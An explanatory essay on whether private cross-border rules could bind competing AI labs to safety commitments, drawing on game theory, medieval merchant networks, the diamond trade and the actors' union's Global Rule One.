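# Private cross-border rules and AI safety: what unions, professions and industries teach about commitments between AI companies

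## What is a private cross-border rule, and why might AI need one?

A private cross-border rule is a rule that a non-state body makes and applies to people or firms in more than one country. The body may be a trade union, a professional association, a group of companies, or a mixture of these. No government enforces the rule directly, but some of these rules still work well. American film actors turn down jobs abroad because their union forbids them. Nuclear power companies let engineers from foreign operators inspect their plants and report faults. Other private rules have little effect in practice.

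Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Private cross-border rules are relevant to them because they compete with one another, sell worldwide, and have made safety promises, most of which no court would enforce. Other trades have faced a similar problem, some for decades, and have left a record of what worked.

### What counts as one

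Academics usually call private cross-border rule-making "transnational private regulation". *Transnational Private Regulation* (Verbruggen and Paiement, 2017), a survey of the literature, describes private actors who pursue regulatory aims beyond the borders of any one state. These actors set a standard in advance, monitor compliance, and have some means of enforcing it. By that definition, a joint statement of principles that nobody checks is barely a rule. The oldest example is arguably the *lex mercatoria*, the customary law that medieval merchants applied among themselves. Modern examples cover food safety, advertising, banking, labour conditions, forestry and the technical workings of the internet.

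Joining is normally voluntary, but leaving or breaking the rules may have consequences. Cafaggi, in *New Foundations of Transnational Private Regulation*, writes that once parties have joined, the rules are legally binding and a breach can bring legal sanctions. That describes a union's membership contract, or an agreement with an arbitration clause, better than it describes a corporate pledge. Cafaggi also points out that parties can have very little freedom to stay out. If supermarkets buy only from farms with a certain certificate, a farmer who refuses it will have trouble selling the crop. The supermarkets have leverage, meaning that a rule's supporters can withhold something a rule-breaker needs.

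Private rules differ from treaties, which states make and join, and from national laws, which legislatures pass and courts and police enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how controls on AI chips might work, makes the same distinctions. It separates a domestic regulator, which has authority at home but limited reach abroad, from a treaty body that could inspect sites in every signatory state, and distinguishes both from companies that adopt controls without a legal mandate.

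Under a private cross-border rule, a company owes something to other companies or to an outside body, and cannot release itself from that obligation. A company's own policy is easily confused with such a rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, is a published account of which AI capabilities call for which safeguards, and it applies wherever Anthropic works. But Anthropic can change the policy without anyone else's consent, as it did in February 2026 when it dropped an earlier commitment to pause development under certain conditions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies with similar frameworks. Similarity alone does not make these policies a shared rule.

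Four kinds of private cross-border rule most closely resemble an agreement between AI companies. A union rule binds the union's members, who risk discipline or expulsion if they break it. For instance, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA tells its members not to work for producers who have not signed a contract with the union, and it applies the rule to productions abroad.

A global framework agreement is a signed agreement on labour standards between a multinational company and a global union federation, an international body of national trade unions in one sector. The company promises to respect basic rights, such as the right to organise, throughout its operations and often among its suppliers.

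Professional codes set out how members of an occupation should behave wherever they practise, as the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki does for doctors who run research on human subjects. Much of the codes' force comes from national bodies that can take away a licence, and from the habits of the profession.

An industry safety body is an organisation through which companies in a hazardous trade inspect and correct one another. Nuclear operators set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Its teams review reactors in many countries.

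### Why national law may not be enough

A legislature's authority mostly ends at the border, but an AI model can be on sale in a hundred countries on the day of its release. Chesterman (2026) adds in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that companies tend to look for more permissive jurisdictions when rules differ. International agreements have not solved this problem. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven wealthy states of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none.

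Governments also lack routine ways of telling one another when something goes wrong. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August. Most had the institutions to do so, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The cross-border exchange of information about risks was among the most evident gaps. Public information will not show what governments do quietly, so the true position may be somewhat better.

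Rivalry between states also makes governments reluctant to regulate, because a government that slows its own companies has no assurance that a foreign government will do the same. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium on AI development in September 2026 because, he said, "we will lose our edge to China". Even people who want AI to move more slowly accept part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for federal legislation and for coordination with China on safety, but he rejects a pause, partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Legislators who fear losing to China will vote accordingly, whether or not the fear is accurate.

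Legislation is slow, too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay from June 2026, Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, and that in the same time AI can go from a toy to something that can reshape a country's security. Amodei has a commercial interest in how the law turns out, but the essay explains the delay fairly. In 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what the gravest risks would look like, and a detailed law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real danger. But waiting makes a technology much harder to control, because people come to depend on it. Theorists of technology call this problem the Collingridge dilemma.

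Even after a law passes, its duties can take years to apply. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and most of the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score credit, were due two years later. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay matters less for frontier labs, because the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, and those began to apply in August 2025.

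In the United States the main obstacle has been political. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general statute on frontier AI safety, though it had no shortage of drafts. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described several bipartisan bills in mid-September:

- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks.
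- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted a "kill switch" in the most powerful ones.

None had enough support to pass. Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the whole issue a "hoax". Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators would even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. The day that article appeared, the administration and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set guardrails in the next Congress (Associated Press,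 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move*).

Some American states have passed transparency laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 broadly require developers of the largest models to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. They do not let a regulator approve models before release or set how fast labs build new ones. The Obernolte and Trahan bill would override state laws on AI development for three years. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the White House has proposed a national framework that would also displace state AI laws and would create no new regulatory body.

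The law has the same gap whether a government cannot act or has decided not to, but the reason for the gap affects the objections a private rule may face. A private rule does not intrude on anyone's authority where the state has no reach. But if elected politicians have considered and rejected a restriction, companies that agree to impose it anyway can be accused of overruling the voters.

### How far national law does reach

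National law can still have effects abroad. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the European market, even if the company is based in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Training a frontier model is also so expensive that a lab has good reason to build one version and use one set of safety procedures for everybody. If it does, a European requirement can also protect users in Brazil. California likewise has more influence than its size suggests, because several of the leading labs have their headquarters there.

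States control other things that labs need. Chesterman lists markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. For example, the US government uses export controls on advanced chips to hold back AI developers in China over whom it has no ordinary legal authority.

Market access works best as leverage over companies that want to sell in that market. It has much less effect on a lab that can do without European customers, or on a model that a lab keeps for its own research. It also reflects one jurisdiction's view, which other governments may not share. And as Chesterman observes, a small number of private companies still decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. So "national law cannot reach" is a matter of degree. National law reaches products on sale in a large market fairly well, but it is poor at controlling the relative pace of rival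 labs in countries that distrust each other.

Private rules and public law can also influence each other. Verbruggen and Paiement cite a study by John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos of thirteen cases of global business regulation, which found that states copy industry practice more often than industry copies states. In AI, Williams and Freund note that the labs' own safety frameworks have already served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A private rule might therefore be worth having even if its main use is to show legislators something that works. Cafaggi, Renda and Schmidt (2013), in *Transnational private regulation*, observe that in other fields private cooperation sometimes replaces cooperation between governments and sometimes develops alongside it.

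A private rule will not necessarily appear just because it would be useful. Many scholars explain such rules as a response to global markets that states have failed to govern. The sociologist Tim Bartley, whose work on labour and forestry Verbruggen and Paiement summarise, disagrees. He argues that the certification schemes in those fields came out of political fights over how to regulate global business, and the compromises that ended them. If he is right, we can infer little from the gap in AI law about whether labs will fill it. We would need to know who is pushing them to do so and what leverage they have.

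### Three tests

Three questions help to judge any private cross-border rule, whether it governs actors, clothing brands or AI companies.

A rule needs some source of pressure to make people comply, and somebody has to be able to check whether they do. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, compares four settings for governance and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Enforcement there rests on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. Three of the study's mechanisms cannot work at all in that setting, because each needs a trusted outsider to verify a company's claims and the companies have only one another. The ratings could rise if the industry paid for accredited laboratories or independent auditors. Much of the weakness therefore comes from the lack of an outside verifier, and an industry could in principle supply one.

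To defect is to break a shared rule, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Rivals in a race have an obvious motive to do so. An agreement may survive cheating by a few small firms but collapse when its largest member leaves. Non-signatories are a separate problem. A capable firm that never accepted the rule isn't breaking it, and the rule's members may have no leverage over that firm.

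A rule-maker's legitimacy covers both people's acceptance of its authority and the good grounds they may have for accepting it. Verbruggen and Paiement think private regulators start at a disadvantage because they usually have no representative structure or grant of power from a state, and parliamentary committees, ombudsmen and courts do not readily supervise them. Some have still won acceptance. But a union can at least point to members who vote, whereas an agreement between a handful of AI companies would affect people all over the world who had no part in making it.

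## When will rivals keep a promise that no court enforces?

Rivals keep a promise that no court enforces only while each of them expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people choose, describes fairly exactly when that happens. It also shows which quantities an agreement between frontier labs would have to change.

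### The game and the condition

Suppose two labs agree to spend three months testing every new model before they start on a stronger one. If both keep the rule in a given round, each earns a payoff of R, say 3. If one lab secretly skips the tests while its rival runs them, it gets ahead and earns T (the temptation), say 5, and the rival gets nothing. If both skip them, each earns P, say 1. In a single round, a lab earns more by skipping whatever its rival does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival tests and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. So both labs skip the tests and earn 1, although both could have had 3. Economists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

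The answer changes when labs face the same choice repeatedly, because a lab that cheats today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab gives to the next period relative to the present one. At d = 0.9, the lab cares about the next period almost as much as the present one. Let q be the chance that the rival detects a breach in the period when it happens, and let F be the penalty for a detected breach.

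A lab that cheats gains T − R at once. If the rival finds out, cooperation ends, and from the next period onwards the cheat earns P instead of R. A loss of R − P in every period, for ever, is worth (R − P)/(1 − d) at the moment it begins. The cheat also pays F. All this starts one period later, so the lab multiplies it by d, and it happens only on detection, so the lab multiplies it by q as well. Keeping the rule is the better choice when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

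d × q × [(R − P)/(1 − d) + F] ≥ T − R

A lab that cheats undetected faces the same choice in the next period, so the condition that rules out cheating once also rules out cheating repeatedly.

With the payoffs above, T − R and R − P are both 2. Without a penalty, d must be at least 0.5 if detection is certain, and at least 0.8 if the rival detects only one breach in four. If d is only 0.6 and the rival still detects one breach in four, the loss of cooperation is worth 5 and the expected loss from cheating is 0.25 × 0.6 × (5 + F). For that loss to match the gain of 2 from cheating, the penalty F must be at least about 8.3, more than four times the gain. Better detection could replace the penalty, but with d at 0.6 the labs would need to catch two breaches in three.

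Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If two labs each expect the other to cheat, both will cheat, however patient they are.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies could face a dilemma of this kind. In most industries, customers, liability law and regulators give companies a reason to sell safe products. They think this is the most likely reason that drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed anything the company could pay. When one lab cuts its testing to save time, its rivals have a reason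 to cut theirs. If they all do, they may end up in much the same positions in the race, but with riskier systems.

The argument depends on there being at least a moderate advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues admit that there may not be one, since latecomers to a market often do better. They also define cooperation narrowly, so labs that agree not to compete by cutting safety can still compete over everything else.

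They list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and three of them correspond to letters in the condition. A larger shared gain from cooperating raises R, a smaller advantage from cheating lowers T, and a heavier shared loss when everyone cheats lowers P. The fourth factor is that a lab loses little if it keeps the rule while its rival breaks it. The condition leaves that payoff out because it describes a lab deciding whether to cheat a partner it trusts, but the payoff matters a great deal to a lab that doubts its partner. The fifth is trust that the others will cooperate.

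Trust is not enough to secure cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because a lab does better by cheating even when its rival is certain to cooperate. Trust matters once something removes that advantage. For example, if liability or bad publicity cut T, the payoff for cheating on a cooperating rival, from 5 to 2, a lab would do best to keep the rule whenever it thought its rival at least 50% likely to do the same. A lab can then make an agreement more stable by letting others see what it is doing. Askell and colleagues warn that if one side visibly loses trust, the other side has reason to trust less too.

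### How merchants managed it

In the eleventh century, Jewish traders known as the Maghribis shipped goods around the Muslim Mediterranean and relied on agents in distant ports to sell them. An agent could run off with the cargo or lie about the price it fetched. According to *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012), agents stayed honest mainly because they feared for their reputation in the whole group. A cheat stood to lose the business of the merchant he had robbed and of every other Maghribi who heard about it. In terms of the condition, the traders' constant letters raised q, and the group's boycott added a large F to the loss of a single client.

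One of Greif's examples is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. When word spread that he had embezzled another Maghribi's money, merchants as far away as Sicily cut ties with him. A historian whom Greif quotes says Abūn later cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network, so a boycott based on gossip can also ruin an innocent trader.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, call Greif's account untenable. They find no example that shows a coalition existed. Some of the traders had a network of trusted associates, but it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. The Maghribis also used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents, and Edwards and Ogilvie say that Abūn's accusers made their charge in court.

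Greif replies that the word in Abūn's letter is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered, and that he had never denied that the traders used courts. He thinks the issue is how much the traders depended on the courts. He counts four disputes over agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim ones, in all the secondary sources his critics cite for their claim. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving papers are too skewed a sample to measure how important the courts were. They have a point, since most of the evidence comes from documents people left unsystematically in a synagogue in old Cairo.

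Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, reexamined more than 200 of the letters. Her account is closer to Greif's on the courts and arguably closer to his critics' on the coalition. In her account, a network of local clusters joined by a few bridges could have spread reputations well enough for the traders to manage with little or no help from public courts. Reputation clearly did much to make traders keep their promises, but we probably cannot tell from the letters whether it would have been enough with no court in the background.

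Gossip works less well as a trading community grows. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which traders keep changing partners. In their model, honest trade can survive even between people who will never meet again if everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, because a cheat's next partner punishes him. When traders know nothing about a new partner's past, they all cheat at every opportunity.

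Their remedy is a private judge, inspired by the "law merchant" of medieval Europe and the trade fairs of Champagne. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a fee to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments. If one trader then cheats, the other can appeal to the judge, who awards damages. The judge cannot collect the money, but keeps a public record of who has failed to pay, and other traders refuse to deal honestly with anyone on it.

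Each step must be in a selfish trader's interest. The judge hears complaints only from traders who made the enquiry beforehand, which gives them a reason to make it. Damages must be high enough to deter cheating and make complaining worthwhile, but low enough that the loser would rather pay than give up the trade. In one worked example, cheating is seven times as profitable as an honest deal, the enquiry costs a third of the honest profit, and half of any damages is lost in the transfer. The system still works if traders give their next deal 0.9 times the weight of the present one.

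The upper limit on damages matters for AI. In the example with d at 0.6, continued cooperation is worth at most 5 more to a lab than the collapse of cooperation. No lab would voluntarily pay a penalty of 8.3 to stay in the agreement, so somebody would need the power to take it, perhaps from a deposit.

The history is also disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced the contracts at the fairs. If they are right, Champagne is not an example of a system of private judges, though the mathematics still shows that one could work.

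The diamond trade is a better-documented case. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members had to agree to take disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators. Members brought about 150 disputes a year, and most ended in a settlement. The club could fine, suspend or expel a dealer. If a dealer did not comply with a decision within ten working days, the club posted his picture in its clubrooms and told the other exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty, which had agreed to enforce one another's judgments as far as local law allowed. If he paid promptly, the club kept the dispute secret.

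Bernstein describes a dealer's reputation as a kind of bond, because a dealer who breaks his word loses future deals and the profit on them. The club made that bond valuable because dealers found it hard to do without the club, whose members handled around 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States.

The arbitrators suspended dealers more often than they expelled them, because an expelled dealer had little left to lose and might sue. The winner of an arbitration could also ask a New York court to confirm the award, which gave it the force of a court judgment. Winners rarely needed to, partly because losers did not want a court case to make their conduct public.

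A reputation bond also weakens when business moves outside the club, because dealers then have less to fear from exclusion. Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes how low-wage workers in India have displaced Western merchants, and how De Beers, long the dominant supplier of rough diamonds, has begun to bypass middlemen and sell directly to consumers.

### Why AI labs are a harder case

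A handful of companies can monitor one another more easily than thousands of merchants can, which should help, but they will find it harder to punish a cheat. Milgrom and colleagues note that a reputation system may work only if it covers enough traders and trades. A merchant who shunned a dishonest agent could find another, but frontier labs mostly compete with one another, so they have little business to withdraw. Their obvious way to retaliate is to start racing too, which would hurt them and, if racing is as dangerous as they assumed when they agreed not to, everyone else. A lab tempted to cheat may therefore reasonably guess that its rivals would rather forgive it than retaliate.

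A large enough lead could make the condition impossible to meet. If d is 0.9, one breach in four is detected and there is no penalty, the agreement survives any temptation up to T = 7.5. It fails if getting ahead once is worth 10 or 20. The condition also assumes that a cheat falls back to P after detection. A lab whose secret work has put it far ahead might keep earning more than R even then, and no amount of patience would make it keep the agreement. Askell and colleagues discuss the possibility that a sudden jump in capability would leave rivals years behind and allow the leader to undermine them. In 2019 they called the case for a definite finishing line speculative. If the race has no finishing line and the labs keep overtaking one another, it looks much more like the repeated game.

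Nobody knows how long the game will last, either. If the labs knew which round was the last, they would have no reason to keep the rule in that round, and so no reason to keep it in the round before, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the end prevents this, but the chance that the game will stop still lowers d. If a lab gives next year 0.9 of the weight of this year and sees a one-in-three chance that the game will be over by then, its d is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. Askell and colleagues observe that very rapid progress, even without a sudden jump, may make AI development more like a single round than a repeated game.

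The value of P also depends on how dangerous racing is, and labs disagree about that. Suppose one lab thinks it would suffer little if the agreement collapsed, and puts P at 2.5 instead of 1. Even if every breach is detected, it will keep the rule only if d is at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 for its more worried rival. If only one breach in four is detected, d must be at least about 0.94. The more worried lab can work this out, so it will expect the other to cheat and will have less reason to hold back itself.

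In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that whether rival firms restrain themselves depends heavily on the size of the risk. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that current safety can handle, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Of the two main patterns they compare, racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the risk is low, while a high risk leads the firms to restrain themselves without any government involvement. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, so the outcome may depend a good deal on what the firms expect of each other. Patience and faster progress in safety both favour restraint. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its internal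 capabilities can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

The firms in this model consider only their own lost profits. This assumption is pessimistic, because a firm that also cared about harm to the public would be more willing to hold back. The firms also agree on how large the risk is, which is an optimistic assumption.

People may not respond to the size of a risk as such models suggest. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers play a race of at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of stopping after each further round. Unsafe moves brought more money and faster progress, but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. In an exploratory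 analysis, they found that players were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had done so. There was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect.

The volunteers were not running companies, and each risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Still, their habit of answering one unsafe move with another is relevant to agreements between labs, because it makes retaliation a believable threat but also means that a single suspected breach could end the agreement.

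Vague promises will often cause suspicion. When dealers closed a sale on the floor of the diamond club, an employee weighed the stone and issued an official slip, which the arbitrators treated as definitive. Labs have no equivalent record of whether their testing was "adequate". A company may also break a safety agreement without intending to, as Askell and colleagues point out. If the others abandon the rule for good after any apparent breach, one mistake can end the agreement. Shorter punishments reduce this risk but deter less. With the original payoffs, certain detection and no penalty, a single period of retaliation would deter only a lab that cared about the next period as much as the present one. Two periods would lower the required d to about 0.62, so labs that could detect breaches reliably could safely forgive some of them.

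## How does an actors' union enforce one rule worldwide?

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, uses its members' leverage over producers to apply one rule wherever they work. A producer who cannot hire the actors audiences want may have no film to sell. Frontier labs have much less leverage over a rival that breaks an agreement, because they have little business to withdraw from it.

Under Global Rule One, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA may not work, or agree to work, for an employer who has not signed the union's "basic minimum agreement", a contract that sets minimum pay and conditions. According to the union's *What is Global Rule One?*, the rule applies worldwide to any kind of work that a national union agreement covers, including films, scripted television and commercials. For other work, it normally applies only while the union is trying to organise the employers, though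 the National Board can extend it. Members should assume that the rule applies until the union confirms that it does not.

The rule binds only the actors. A Romanian producer who has never dealt with SAG-AFTRA can offer a part to an American actor without breaking it, but the actor who accepts risks a fine. The producer must therefore sign a union contract or hire somebody else. Unions can organise actors to refuse such work because American law largely exempts unions from antitrust rules, an exemption that competing companies lack.

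### Taking the rule abroad

The Screen Actors Guild, which merged with a broadcasting union in 2012 to form SAG-AFTRA, had enforced the rule inside the United States since its early days. It began enforcing it abroad on 1 May 2002, when producers were moving a lot of filming to cheaper countries such as Canada and Australia. UPI reported that April that, according to the guild, its members' non-union work overseas had cost its pension and health fund $23 million since 1996. The guild expected another $35.8 million in losses over the next five years if it didn't enforce the rule abroad.

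The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the big studios, told the guild to stop. The alliance's president, Nick Counter, argued that enforcing the rule abroad would violate the guild's contract with the studios, and he asked actors' agents not to help. The guild replied that the rule was consistent with the contract, and went ahead.

Hundreds of well-known actors, including Harrison Ford and Samuel L. Jackson, had endorsed the rule in newspaper advertisements. Their support mattered because they were the hardest actors for foreign producers to replace, although they needed the union's protection least. Wendie Malick, a television star who had often worked in Canada, said producers treated her well but could abuse lesser-known actors who had no guild contract.

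British producers objected too. Their trade body, Pact, had just settled a strike by agreeing a new contract with Equity, the British actors' union. Pact feared that the guild's terms would override that contract for any British actor who belonged to both unions, Screen Daily reported. One producer called the rule "American imperialism". In early April the guild said that it would apply the rule only to actors living mainly in the United States, which exempted foreign members who had worked on American films but lived elsewhere (Screen Daily, 2002). Equity's contract could therefore still cover most British actors on British films.

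### From the contract check to the courtroom

Enforcement starts before an actor takes a job. Members must call their local union office to find out whether a producer has signed, and SAG-AFTRA asks them for the producer's name, the location and the type of work. The call serves much the same purpose as the enquiry to a private judge in the model by Milgrom and colleagues. It can also lead to new union employers, since SAG-AFTRA invites members to work with its staff to turn a non-union project into a union one.

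The union sometimes warns all its members about a particular production or company. SAG-AFTRA's *Global Rule One* page includes seven such warnings from between May 2018 and May 2024, about films and audiobook producers among others. In July 2024 the union withdrew a notice against the production *The Peppermint Twist*. Because the union can withdraw a notice, a producer still has a reason to reach an agreement with it after the warning has gone out.

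If an actor takes the job anyway, other members can report it confidentially. Fellow members conduct the disciplinary proceedings and can reprimand, censure, fine, suspend or expel the actor, according to SAG-AFTRA's notice to members, *Global Rule One* (2013). The threat of discipline is useful when employers approach actors directly. During a strike against video game companies, SAG-AFTRA learned that one of the companies was offering members non-union performance-capture work, in which sensors record an actor's movements for use in animation. Global Rule One covered that project even though the strike order did not.

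The process is different for producers who have signed a union contract, because the union can enforce the contract, in court if necessary. UFO Pictures signed one in 2019. Romano Law's *SAG-AFTRA's Battle Against Foreign Production Skirting* (2024) describes how the company then underpaid the cast of *Beyond the Law*, an action film it shot in Romania, and failed to make the right contributions to their pension and health funds. The company had received a waiver meant for low-budget productions and broke its terms, according to a Hollywood Reporter summary reproduced in Mad Cornish Projectionist's *SAG-AFTRA Files Lawsuit Over Production Skirting Bargaining Agreement By Shooting Overseas*.

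The union took UFO Pictures to arbitration and won about $163,000. The company did not pay, so in November 2024 the union asked a federal court in California to enforce the award. The judge ordered payment the following July (Brill, 2025, *Producer Ordered To Pay Union $163K After Romania Shoot*). The process was slow, since the actors had made the film in 2019, but the union obtained a court order over work done in Romania without help from a Romanian court.

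Like the New York diamond dealers, the union relied on binding arbitration, whose awards courts will enforce. Arbitration worked against UFO Pictures because the company had signed a contract and a California court had authority over it. If the company had never signed, the union could have disciplined its own members for taking the job but would have had no contract claim against the company.

### How often actors break the rule

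After a year of enforcement abroad, the guild counted more than 100 foreign films shot under its terms that might not have been otherwise. Screen Daily reported 60 in Canada, 12 in Britain and more than 30 elsewhere, including China, India and the Czech Republic. This suggests that many foreign producers would rather sign a contract than lose a guild member. But the guild was judging its own policy, and nobody independently compared the results with what would have happened without it. The count also leaves out producers who avoided the rule by hiring non-members.

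The best evidence on breaches comes from voice actors. In an anonymous survey, the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) asks full members of SAG-AFTRA whether they have ever done forbidden non-union work. In NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2024), 309 people said they had. The figure was 254 out of 1,305 respondents in the 2025 edition and 154 out of 1,379 in the 2026 edition.

In 2025, 19% of all respondents admitted a breach, compared with 11% in 2026. These figures understate the share among union members who answered, because some respondents did not belong to the union. The figures are also weak evidence about film actors, who may find it harder to work unnoticed than someone recording an advertisement at home.

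The falling numbers are also not evidence of better compliance. In 2024 NAVA asked about non-union jobs in work "covered by a SAG-AFTRA contract", but in later surveys it asked about "unsanctioned non-union work". Each time, it asked whether a member had *ever* broken the rule, so the true answer for anyone who had broken it by 2025 was still yes in 2026. The drop between those two years therefore probably reflects who took the survey, how candid they were, or how many rule-breakers had left the union.

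Some actors said they took non-union work because it was more plentiful and paid better. Others did not want to lose regular clients, or could find little union work in regional and foreign-language markets. One was "not in a position to turn down work when offered". In repeated-game terms, an actor who needs this month's fee gives little weight to the future, and one who gets few union jobs has little to lose if the union finds out. Several complained that the union did not support voice actors, and one said it was too slow to answer questions about rates. A union has to answer quickly if it wants members to check with it before every job.

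Actors can also lawfully opt out of the rule. American law allows workers to resign from a union, keep paying it fees, and still take jobs under its contracts, according to Backstage's *Risky Business*. The arrangement, known as "financial core", grew out of a dispute that began in 1959, when the car workers' union wanted non-members at General Motors to help pay for its bargaining. Actors who choose it can do both union and non-union work, but they lose their vote in the union and may not advertise themselves as members.

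SAG-AFTRA's *Is Someone Pressuring You to go Financial Core?* warns that reinstatement can be slow and expensive for actors who choose financial core, that many colleagues regard them as strike-breakers, and that their union earnings tend to fall. Even if their earnings do fall, financial core may not be the cause, since actors with little union work have the most reason to choose it. Either way, the option limits what the union can demand, because an actor who finds the rule too burdensome can give up membership and still take union jobs.

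The rule looks weakest where employers can do without union members. NextGen News Network (2023), a blog, cites a Hollywood Reporter estimate that the share of commercials using non-union actors rose from 5–10% in 1999 to 50–70% in 2019. This second-hand estimate may be rough, but a shift close to that size would mean that many advertisers stopped needing the union while it was extending its rule abroad.

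### Digital replicas and synthetic performers

With AI, a producer can use a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of an actor's voice or likeness, without employing the actor for the performance. In March 2023 SAG-AFTRA announced that Global Rule One covered replicas. Members may not let an employer simulate their voice or likeness for a new performance unless the employer has signed a union contract, so an actor could now break the rule without performing. The union did not need the studios to agree, because it was interpreting a rule for its own members.

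The union did need the studios to agree on how they would use replicas, and that was one cause of the actors' strike later in 2023. The strike ended with a contract that required consent and payment for many uses. A new agreement with the studios extends those terms from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Members approved it on 4 June 2026 with more than 90% of the vote, though only about 19% of those eligible voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

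The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) summarizes the agreement's AI terms. During a strike, producers may not use an actor's replica for work that requires the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do. Without that clause, studios could keep making films with replicas of striking actors. Producers must also restrict access to replicas and protect them from copying. A producer who transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for how that company uses it, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the same duties, including arbitration. An agreement between AI labs would need similar rules on copying and transfer, since a lab can also copy or sell a model.

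A synthetic performer, which the contract calls a "Synthetic", is harder for the union to control because it copies no identifiable actor, so nobody has to consent and there is no member to discipline. The contract covers AI-generated characters that look like real human performers, fill a role for which the producer has hired nobody, and do not have a human voice. Producers state that they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it adds "significant additional value" to the film. It must add that value even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid.

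A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain with it. If the producer breaks these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than the fee a human actor would have earned. Damages limited to that fee would deter little, since the union will not notice every breach.

Observers had expected the union to demand a simpler remedy, the "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer using a synthetic performer would have paid the equivalent of an actor's wage into a fund. According to studio sources in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the studios would not accept the idea because they did not want to set a price for something they had not yet done. The two sides also left "significant additional value" undefined.

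The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, sees an advantage in this. A studio cannot predict what an arbitrator will decide, and he expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which could disrupt a filming schedule. "Uncertainty is itself a deterrent," he told TheWrap. Uncertainty may deter studios in the first few cases, but if an arbitrator accepts a weak justification, other studios will know they can offer similar ones.

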